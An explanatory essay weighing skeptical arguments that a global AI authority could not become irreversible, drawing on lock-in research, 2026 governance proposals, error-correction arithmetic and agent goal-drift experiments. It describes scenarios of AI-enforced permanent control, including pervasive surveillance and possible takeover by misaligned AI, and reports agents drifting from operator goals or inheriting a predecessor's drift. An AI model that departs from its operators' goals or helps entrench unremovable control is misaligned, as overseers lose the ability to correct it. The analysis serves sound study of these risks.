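# Skeptical arguments that a global AI authority could not become irreversible

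## What "irreversible" can mean for a global AI authority

A global AI authority would be a worldwide body with the power to license, inspect, restrict or itself run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). None exists as of 2026. The case for one is mostly about safety: AI crosses borders easily, a failure in one country can harm people in another, and a company that dislikes one government's rules can move somewhere more permissive. But a body strong enough to stop anyone on Earth from building dangerous AI could also do much else, and some writers fear that nobody could ever remove or reform it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives a version of this worry as one reason for the work. It suggests that a very stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole long-term future.

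Skeptics doubt that a global AI authority could become irreversible. Institutions split into factions, lose their funders and drift from their founders' aims, and such an authority might well do the same. The strength of this argument depends on what "irreversible" means, and people use the word in at least three senses. They also picture very different authorities, from a small inspectorate to something close to a world government.

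Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Alignment refers to whether an AI system pursues the goals its operators intend; a misaligned system pursues others. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once weights leave the developer's control, nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They assume roughly human-level AI and think superhuman ability matters little to their argument, so the fear of a permanent authority does not depend on superhuman AI.

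### Proposals, and how they stood in late 2026

Most proposals borrow the design of an existing organization, and those organizations differ greatly in power. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) names three popular models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research for governments but has no authority over them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but it has no force of its own to punish a state that does. CERN is a European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together. In its strongest form, a CERN for AI would build and hold the most advanced systems itself, so that no single country or company did.

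An October 2026 commentary in IPS Journal, by a former chief of staff at the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), offers more modest precedents. Governments created the International Energy Agency quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The Basel Committee, which brings banking supervisors together, works because its members send officials with roughly the same mandate. AI has no equivalent, since few countries have an AI ministry and those that do give it no power to investigate or sanction firms. The commentary also recommends an independent technical body like the one behind the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, where members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so a single objector cannot block a verdict.

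The most extreme case is the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine, which a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and equip to defend itself against any opponent. It is a thought experiment about what is feasible, and nothing that governments signed in 2026 comes close to it.

The document that governments did sign was modest. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which concerns the most advanced AI systems, with twenty-two leaders as signatories. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, asked governments for common standards, and asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain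 capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Call is not binding, does not set up an agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to the account that accompanies Aguirre (2026) in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, wants licensing and a halt to the most dangerous work, but he asks each country to impose these itself.

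Support grew in the autumn but did not produce an institution. More than 30 political leaders had endorsed an international AI agency by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). On 9 November, nine heads of state and government, this time including those of France and Britain, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On a new body, the signatories only recognized the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

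Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The organizers were not seeking a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

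We can infer little about the long run from this. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed AI institutions in 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. But he also argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis: the League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, an authority built after an AI catastrophe could look quite unlike the one people are cautiously exploring now.

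### Three claims inside one word

Someone who calls a global AI authority irreversible may mean any of the following.

- *Institutional survival*: the authority goes on existing, whatever it does and however weak it is.
- *Policy fixity*: nobody can change the authority's rules or goals, including the people who run it.
- *Unchallengeable power*: nobody outside the authority can remove it or make it change.

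In practice, these do not always occur together. International organizations commonly survive without much capacity to act. On 4 December 2026 the UN Security Council still had not agreed on a successor to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). In the ninth informal ballot, on 20 November, the leading candidate had ten votes in favour and four against. Two of the votes against came from permanent members, and one permanent member's veto is enough to stop a candidate. The UN Charter has no procedure for a vacancy in the post, according to Fakti.bg's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres*. If the post were vacant in January, the Council and the Assembly could still meet, but they would face restrictions on key appointments and on adopting a budget. The UN is far from powerless in general, so this is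 only a partial illustration, but a few members can leave the organization without a head while its existence is not in question.

AI policy offers a smaller example of institutions surviving while the priorities around them changed. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments launched safety institutes on several continents. Within two years the British and American institutes had new names, and the organizers of the 2025 summit had replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", as Chesterman recounts.

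A powerful authority can also change its goals. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties controlled the police, the army and most of the economy. Yet the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries was succession, as new leaders with different goals replaced those who died or left. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged, which suggests that most lose office for reasons other than old age. This is compatible with Caplan's argument, which concerns how policy changes after rulers leave, not how long they last.

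During its long isolation, Japan almost completely suppressed firearms. Its government rearmed after a US fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because it feared a fight with well-equipped foreigners. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this example from Jared Diamond. Strictly speaking, the government reversed its own rule, but the rule had held at home and lasted only while Japan faced no stronger power. A global authority that faced no outside power would escape that kind of pressure.

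An authority would have unchallengeable power without policy fixity if no rival could overthrow it but it still changed its rules whenever citizens voted to change them. This has no clean historical example, because nobody has ever held unchallengeable power over the whole world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an authority would be open to the objection that nobody can remove it, but not to the objection that its rules are frozen.

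This matters for the skeptic because a good reason to doubt one of the three claims can leave the others untouched. If member states stop paying, the authority loses its power but may survive as an institution. If copies of advanced AI spread beyond its reach, its power may no longer be unchallengeable, but its rules need not change. If its goals drift over the centuries, its policies are not fixed, but people could still be living under a ruler they cannot remove and can no longer predict. The frightening case is fixed policy combined with unchallengeable power, while survival alone may do no worse than waste money.

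### Lock-in: "cannot" or "will not"

Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, but they disagree about how to define it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for a situation in which key aspects of civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterward.

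They rejected Ord's definition because it depends on whether somebody has the ability to make a change, so anyone applying it must first decide who counts and what options those people or machines have. That is hard with entities built to dislike certain changes. Suppose an AI system administers the authority's charter and can edit the text, but never will because it was engineered with a deep aversion to amending it. Whether the charter is "almost impossible to change" then depends on whether the AI's unused ability counts, which Ord's definition doesn't specify. An observer can still estimate how likely the charter is to change.

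The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar objection about human rulers in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). People in power may be able to change their views and reshape society, yet continue not to. He considers these among the central cases that a concept of lock-in should capture, and a definition that requires change to be impossible misses them.

The definitions can disagree about the same authority. Suppose that four long-run arrangements for controlling advanced AI are equally likely today, at 25% each. States then create an authority that adopts one of them, and a very well-informed observer now gives that arrangement 94% and the others 2% each. This is lock-in by the uncertainty definition. Yet the authority's board might have the legal right to switch arrangements by a simple majority at any meeting, in which case Ord's wording seems not to apply.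 The observer comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who describe the relevant probability as the forecast of someone who has watched millions of civilizations like ours and still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random.

The newer definition has drawbacks, which its supporters admit. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to persuasion. "Notable" and "significantly" are also vague, so MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no exact threshold.

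As stated in the list above, policy fixity and unchallengeable power are both claims about what cannot happen, so they have the same problem as Ord's definition. The workable reading of each is that change is very unlikely over the period in question, even if someone or something could in theory bring it about. A skeptic therefore has to show that some person or machine not only could change the authority but has a reasonable chance of doing so.

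Lock-in also differs from all three claims because it describes an event rather than an institution, and the event's effects can outlast the institution that caused it. This makes the skeptic's job harder. Human extinction is lock-in on the uncertainty definition, and so is the departure of many independent groups into space, if it makes global coordination permanently infeasible. MacAskill gives the example of the United States or China becoming the global hegemon after the creation of aligned superhuman AI. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country won could still shape the long run. Similarly, an authority that collapsed after eighty years might already have determined which AI systems were built or who could leave Earth. Skeptics could therefore show that an authority would not last without showing that founding it was reversible.

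### Three stages of an authority

Arguments about permanence often go wrong because one side is picturing today's UN and the other an empire run by machines. Distinguishing three stages, based on whose cooperation the authority needs, helps avoid this confusion.

In the human-run stage, the authority has a human staff, uses AI similar to 2026 systems, and relies on states for money, access and force. Anything that grew out of the Finnish-Norwegian Call would start at this stage. The staff can quit, leak information or quarrel, and governments can refuse to let inspectors in.

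In the automated stage, AI does nearly all of the authority's own work, so its staff no longer matter much, but states still hold the armies and industry. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that many coups have succeeded because essential supporters, such as the military, launched them or let them happen. An institution whose critical functions run on AI aligned with its goals has no such supporters to lose, though it can still lose its member states.

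In the dominant stage, the authority has uncontested military and economic superiority and any number of AI systems that reliably serve it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution in this situation could keep its position for at least millions of years. The reliability of the AI systems matters because an authority with a vast but misaligned AI workforce would not control the world, though its AI might.

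Some reasons for doubt, perhaps including staff factions, may hold in the human-run stage but fail in the dominant one. Such a reason still matters if it keeps the authority from leaving the human-run stage, so each reason needs to be tested both for whether it holds in a given stage and for whether it blocks the passage to the next. That passage could be slow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution need not be very stable at the start. It could invest enough to last a few decades, use that time to become stable for a few centuries, and decide along the way what to preserve, without anyone choosing at a single moment to make it permanent.

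States control the last step. While they hold the armies and the industry, the authority can become dominant only if they hand over the means or do not stop it from building its own.

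## The argument that advanced AI could make an institution permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted *AGI and Lock-in* in October 2022, and MacAskill calls it the best discussion of lock-in he knows. They describe five possible long-term futures. Humanity might die out within a million years. Competition might turn intelligent life into something that cares only about reproducing. Moral reflection might lead everyone to the same goal. The choices of intelligent beings might stay so uncertain that nobody could ever predict the next thousand years. They defend the fifth, in which people could stabilize many features of society for millions or trillions of years, with early events deciding which of many possible forms lasts. Skeptics of a permanent authority are usually closer to the fourth, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider unlikely.

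The argument is that, given AGI, an institution could preserve its goals in full detail, carry them out faithfully, and stop anyone from disrupting it.

### Preserving the goals

Writing already lets people bind their successors to some extent, but a text only covers the questions its author thought of. Nobody can determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates, because they didn't record enough of their views. AGI would let an institution preserve a mind instead. If whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks as that person did) became possible, the founders could store their own minds. Otherwise, they could train an AI system and discuss edge cases with it at length, until it could predict how they would want each one settled.

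Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could use this method to preserve, for example, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. If somebody later invented a weapon the founders had never heard of, officials could consult the stored judge instead of arguing over the wording of the ban. Digital error correction, which uses redundant data to repair random faults, would protect the judge from decay, and copies in many places would protect it from fires and earthquakes. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy it. The method does not suit every goal, since some values include an objection to permanence.

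### Carrying them out faithfully

Preserving an institution's goal perfectly does not help if its staff ignore it, and human staff have other desires, such as survival, status and sex. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AI systems could be more reliable, because developers could design them to pursue the intended goal more single-mindedly, test them in many simulated crises and perhaps read their thoughts directly. They concede that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling each other, and they only "suspect" that enough time and effort would solve the problem.

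An AI system that starts out aligned might not stay that way. Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but an AI's goals can still change when it correctly processes a new experience. If its values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, it is hard to be confident that learning would never shift them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several defences. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to a well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI judge, brief each one differently and compare the answers. Systems with less exposure to the world could supervise those with more. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could pick an option that was clearly not catastrophic and stop considering the matter. At the extreme, it could halt all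 progress in philosophy, or in both philosophy and technology, to prevent scrutiny that its values would not withstand.

Two commenters on the forum copy of *AGI and Lock-in* found this step too quick. Wei Dai imagined a civilization committed to maximizing pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a more efficient way to produce pleasure, but the argument relies on a widespread flaw in reasoning, so everyone ends up producing something else. Comparing many copies would presumably not help if they shared the flaw. Finnveden broadly agreed. He said a civilization could avoid this by being "unreasonably conservative" and allowing no AI to do anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this seemed a bad idea.

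Michael Plant pointed out that lock-in requires AI alignment to succeed, whereas people who fear AI catastrophe often say it will fail. Finnveden replied that these pessimists doubt humanity will solve alignment in time, but do not claim that it is impossible in principle. The argument that lock-in is feasible therefore survives, but the same person should not assign a high probability to both failed alignment and lock-in through aligned AI in the same period. Failed alignment would do little to support the skeptic's case, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that misaligned AI would then probably rule the world, and people could not easily reverse that either.

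### Preventing disruption

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an authority a dominant institution if it is at the dominant stage and will also try to survive and keep coercive power for as long as possible. An all-powerful authority that intended to follow a charter requiring it to dissolve after fifty years would therefore not qualify.

Strikes and resignations would achieve nothing against a dominant institution if AI did every job that its survival depended on. Opponents who attacked it would have to get past surveillance by loyal AI systems that outnumbered everyone else, which the three authors think a rich AI economy could afford. In an extreme version, each person would have an AI watching them all the time, but the authors think much less would probably be enough. The institution would need to control access to serious military power, stop people from leaving for parts of space that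 it did not govern, and possibly limit the spread of some ideas.

Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that one will destroy humanity or permanently end civilization this century. The global danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes comes mostly from dust that blocks sunlight, and nuclear-powered machines could keep running until it cleared.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain here about cybersecurity. In a centralized world, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that a decentralized world would escape. A loyal AI might also fail to understand what a far more capable disloyal one was doing, so the institution might have to stay at the frontier of AI, possibly by banning anything better. An alien civilization could also turn out to be stronger than the institution, though probably not for billions of years.

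The argument starts with an institution that is already dominant, which in the thought experiment happens because the major powers agree to create and arm it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not try to show that governments would do this, and they think that reaching agreement would be a much larger obstacle than the expense. They speculate that agreement might become easier because governments that distrust each other could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, then arm those systems to enforce it. Once a global AI authority was armed in this way, its member states could no longer bring it down by withdrawing their support.

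### How confident they are, and of what

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption solid, and are less certain about faithful execution. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and some luck with physics and aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society that stable is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% probability that it is feasible.

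This 20% is their degree of belief that people could build such a society. They comment only briefly on whether anyone will, and say that perhaps almost no humans would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later change. In the forum comments, Riedel repeated that they mostly argue for technological feasibility, not likelihood. Wei Dai doubted that feasibility means much by itself. He wrote that if the only workable method wasted 99% of the universe's potential value, the waste would matter more than whether the method worked. On reflection, he thought this might be unfair, because feasibility was already clear to him but might not be to others.

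I think a skeptic should concede much of the argument for a permanent institution. No AI-run institution of this kind has ever existed, so there is no direct data, but an argument can still show that permanence is possible. It does not show how likely its assumptions are to all come true. A skeptic can accept every step and still doubt that states would arm an authority, or that anyone will align its AI in time. The claim that no institution can ever be permanent is much stronger, and defending it requires naming a source of change that AI could not remove.

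### Four reasons past governments did not last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four sources of instability in past states, without claiming that the list is complete.

The most obvious threat to an institution's survival is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A true world government would face no foreign threats, but an AI authority would if the United States or China refused to join.

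Ageing and death can change institutions through the leadership successions discussed earlier, though the evidence on dictators is mixed, and as new generations of voters replace old ones. Medicine might eliminate human ageing. Even if it doesn't, AI systems would not age, and an institution could keep spare copies of them in case of accident or assassination.

New technology can change which values prevail. Farming led people to live closer together, which favoured hierarchy, and probably made people more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, the point at which people have invented every major technology. They could stop sooner if one coalition had such a large lead and so many aligned AI agents that no invention could let a weak faction overtake it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note an exception. An institution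 might want to keep power, obey its population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology then led people to want a different institution, the existing one would have to compromise on one of those aims. An authority that took democracy seriously could end up in this position.

The last source is internal rebellion. Aligned AI would rule out coups that depend on the army or security forces, for the reason given earlier. Rebels can also win by defeating the regime's supporters, but that would be implausible if the institution were vastly stronger than its population.

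These replies mostly assume that the authority has reliable AI servants and is dominant. Reliable AI servants solve the problems of death and disloyal insiders, and dominance protects the authority against foreigners, new technologies and popular revolts. If either assumption fails, several of the old sources of instability return together. An authority still run by humans has neither reliable AI servants nor dominance, so its life expectancy should be much closer to that of past institutions.

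### A constitution that AI enforces

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes steps that could fix a constitution indefinitely if one military power, one allied coalition or a global government dominated the world after AGI.

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the enforcement of it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself. Or every military and police AI and robot might follow the constitution, stop anyone from building AI forces that would not, and refer disputes to the AGI.
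3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. Reload the original AGI to check that the systems doing the daily work have kept their original goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

Storing and reloading copies look like the easy parts. The alignment step needs a scientific solution that nobody has yet, and the enforcement step needs whoever controls the armies and police to hand them over to machines. If a treaty created the authority, its member states would have to do this, and they might well refuse.

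MacAskill does not think the recipe needs a world government. A single country could follow it within its own borders, which would matter for the whole world if that country later became dominant or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also sign an AI-enforced treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the essay, asked what would happen if several such institutions had conflicting values and fought indefinitely. Natural selection might then shape the outcome, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. The full essay's partial answer is that rivals might coexist permanently without changing if defence came to require far fewer resources than attack.

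He also estimates a more than 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of progress as AI improves AI) starts within ten years. He considers a global hegemon "reasonably likely" in the decades after AGI, because a small lead could grow into a decisive one. The recipe does not depend on these judgements.

### Does a history of change predict more change?

The simplest skeptical argument is that everything has always changed, so a global AI authority would too. MacAskill answers that a long period of change can still end in a stable state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot.

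The analogies show that a long period of change can end in permanent rest, but not that society has a stable state to settle into. A roulette ball stops because friction slows it and the wheel has slots, which raises the question of what the equivalents would be in history. MacAskill answers that technology will remove the main causes of change, including death, unreliable successors, rebellion and rivals, a list that largely matches the one from 2022.

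Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more abstractly that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Holden Karnofsky makes a related point in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. Societies that reject lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent. Both arguments assume that society could never leave some states once it entered them. The skeptic disputes that assumption, so neither argument can settle the matter.

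A better reply to the skeptic is that the historical record comes from a world without the relevant technology. Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that for most of history nobody had the means to create a world government that could solve global coordination problems. On this account, competition drove much of historical change. For example, nobody chose farming for humanity. Farmers could feed larger populations, so they tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. A world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle stop this competition. This weakens the inference from past change to future change, but it gives no historical example of a permanent institution.

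MacAskill's use of history is also open to dispute. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he compares society to molten glass, which can be shaped only until it cools, and finds a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists that pattern among three contentious claims he relies on. If history's record of constant change is a poor guide to the future, he needs to explain why its examples of rigidity are a better one.

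Karnofsky's "most important century" series argues that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history, and he names lock-in as one of its weak points. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says most of the series would hold without it. He thinks technology could greatly reduce ageing, generational turnover, natural shocks and the general chaos that limits governments. But he thinks competition between societies would be harder to remove, because a government with total control at home could still be attacked from outside.

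He took that last point partly from the economist Robin Hanson, who had pressed it on his blog Overcoming Bias. In the comments, Hanson said that the only plausible routes to lock-in were a government for the whole civilization or a large local advantage for defence, and that Karnofsky had to show why either was likely. Karnofsky replied that weaker conditions might combine. Attacks might take enough resources that rivals preferred to settle empty space, a few governments might share some norms, and some features of society might be easy to make permanent. Neither gave numbers. For a global AI authority, though, Hanson's demand applies to its creation, because once states have made a single body dominant, one of his two routes is already open.

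When MacAskill's book came out, Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), arguing that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software never dies, yet it "consistently rots". These examples show that longevity alone does not keep values fixed. They are weaker evidence about an institution that keeps its original judge in storage and regularly checks its staff against it, since no firm or city has ever been able to do that.

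Hanson thought that only a very sudden AI takeover, in which one system quickly outgrew everyone else, came close to supporting MacAskill's claim, and he doubted that this would happen. He worried more about MacAskill's remedy, which was to give a central power enough strength to limit competition between values while humanity took time to reflect. Hanson replied that a body strong enough to do this could itself cause lock-in, and guessed that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. He is skeptical of lock-in in general, but his objection to central power applies directly to a strong global AI authority.

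## Whether error correction keeps an institution's goals fixed

Engineers can already store and copy plain data for long periods with very few errors, so Hanson's point that software rots does not apply to it. An institution that wanted to preserve its goals would start by keeping several copies of its charter, or of the AI judge that interprets the charter. It would compare the copies regularly and repair any that differed from the majority.

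### What redundancy achieves

Suppose each copy has a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of three copies fail, leaving no working majority, is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, the probability that at least three fail is about 1 in 100,000.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause, such as a faulty update that every computer installs, makes all the copies fail together. If this has a 0.001 chance of happening each year, the total annual risk cannot fall below 0.001, however many copies the institution adds.

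| Copies | Yearly chance that a majority fails, independent faults only | Yearly chance with a common cause of 0.001 added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.0010003 |

Going from three copies to seven makes independent failure about 870 times less likely but lowers the total risk by less than a quarter.

Some error-correction methods are more efficient than keeping whole copies. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the noisy-channel theorem, which implies that lengthening a sufficiently long message by a constant factor can make its error rate arbitrarily low. John von Neumann showed in 1952 how to get reliable computation from unreliable parts. The machine splits a calculation into steps, runs each step on several pieces of hardware, and passes the most common result to the next step. The redundancy per step only has to grow with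 the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as much redundancy per step as one with a million. These methods assume that faults are largely independent. No code can recover the data if, for example, a meteorite destroys every bit in a computer at once.

In the forum discussion, a reader asked Finnveden how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years, and he estimated about 25 times as much. The institution would store every bit five times, reset each group of five to its majority once a day, and keep the whole archive at five sites. If each site had an accident on one day in a thousand and staff replaced it within a day, there would be a 99.96% chance that at least one site was working at all times. That figure is correct only if the sites fail independently. If a single cause had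 a one-in-a-billion chance each year of destroying all five, the archive would have about a 63% chance of being lost within the billion years.

A global AI authority would not have to last a billion years to be frightening, and storing its goals accurately for a few centuries looks close to a solved problem. Formation Research, a group that looks for ways to prevent lock-in, accepts that digital systems could store values without error indefinitely, and skeptics probably should too. Redundancy would also preserve a goal that was wrong from the start.

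### The same text with a different meaning

A better reply for the skeptic is that error correction preserves bits but not their meaning, which could change in at least three ways while every copy stayed intact.

The authority has to apply its goals to new facts. Suppose its charter requires a licence for any AI system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and then somebody discovers how to train an equally dangerous system with a hundredth of that amount. Every copy of the charter still contains the same number, but keeping that number would let people train dangerous systems without a licence, and lowering it would change the rule. Checking the archived copies would not show which option is faithful to the founders.

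The concepts in a goal can also change. Peter de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. An agent has a goal that refers to things in its model of the world, then adopts a better model in which those things do not exist or are no longer clearly defined. For example, a charter might require a human being to approve every use of force. If engineers later learn to emulate human brains on computers, the authority must decide whether an emulation is a human being, and the founders may never have had an opinion on that question.

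Copies of one AI system that correctly process the same evidence will tend to reach the same conclusion. If that conclusion changes how they understand their goal, the result is a common-cause failure, even though no copy has malfunctioned. The copies will still agree with each other, so comparing them will not reveal the change.

It is hard to tell whether such a shift is value drift or a sensible response to new information. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests three signs of drift. The first is that the updated system's goals clearly contradict the original values. The second is that the original version, given an accurate summary of the updated system's reasoning, would be confident that the updated system had broken a rule it never wanted broken. The third is that the verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the order in which the system heard the arguments. These tests are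 reasonable, but an update could pass all three and still lead to goals the founders would have hated, if the original version had the same blind spot. Distinguishing acceptable adaptation from goal drift is an open problem even for today's much simpler systems, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), and the measures researchers have proposed are early and non-standardized.

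### A flawed argument that persuades everyone

Wei Dai's civilization of misled pleasure-maximizers is an example of this kind of failure. Its archives are intact and still record the goal of maximizing pleasure. The error is in the reasoning that connects the goal to a plan, and everyone in the civilization reasons the same way.

Majority voting among copies of an AI reduces error when each copy is usually right, but it can increase error when an argument exploits a flaw they all share. Suppose such an argument misleads each copy independently with a probability of 0.6. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 copies is wrong about 98% of the time.

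The civilization could try to avoid the problem by adopting a narrower goal, such as making as many copies as possible of one exact design for a pleasure-producing object. Dai saw two difficulties with this. The original design might already be flawed, and a bad argument could still mislead the civilization about how to achieve the goal. His example was a mistaken case for acausal trade, a kind of bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. A global AI authority chartered only to prevent AI catastrophes would have the same trouble, because a persuasive but wrong safety analysis could lead it to approve a system that causes one.

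Finnveden replied that a civilization could make its reasoning more reliable by repeating it under many conditions and having many different people and AI systems review each argument. His best guess was that competent civilizations that cared about being correct would probably succeed, partly because it is hard for many open-minded people with plenty of time to stay wrong forever. He was more pessimistic about civilizations strongly attached to their current views. This is partly reassuring for someone who fears a permanent authority, because the open-mindedness that would catch the flawed argument would also let the authority change its policies for good reasons. An authority that refused to reconsider anything would keep its policies fixed, but would have trouble noticing mistakes in them.

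Good arguments could also change an institution's goals. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that every institution willing to do ambitious philosophy might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values it started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to do some of the philosophy could preserve an arbitrary set of values.

### How well current AI agents keep a goal

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to pursue an operator's written goal over many steps on their own.

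Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The operator told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The researchers ran each condition 20 times and scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much the pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Telling the agent more emphatically that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

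In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its investment decisions in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents seemed to be imitating their own past behaviour, and distance from the original instructions did not seem to be the main cause of drift. Drift mostly fell when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and it rose when they filled the record with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies. However, most of the correlations behind the imitation explanation were not statistically significant.

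Newer models did much better on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except GPT-4o mini kept its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several of them continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. The effect depends heavily on the setting, since most models recovered after inheriting a record of drift in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients. An institution's AI systems would inherit case files and precedents from their predecessors, and if they mostly follow those files, keeping perfect copies of the charter would not help much to keep the institution's goals fixed.

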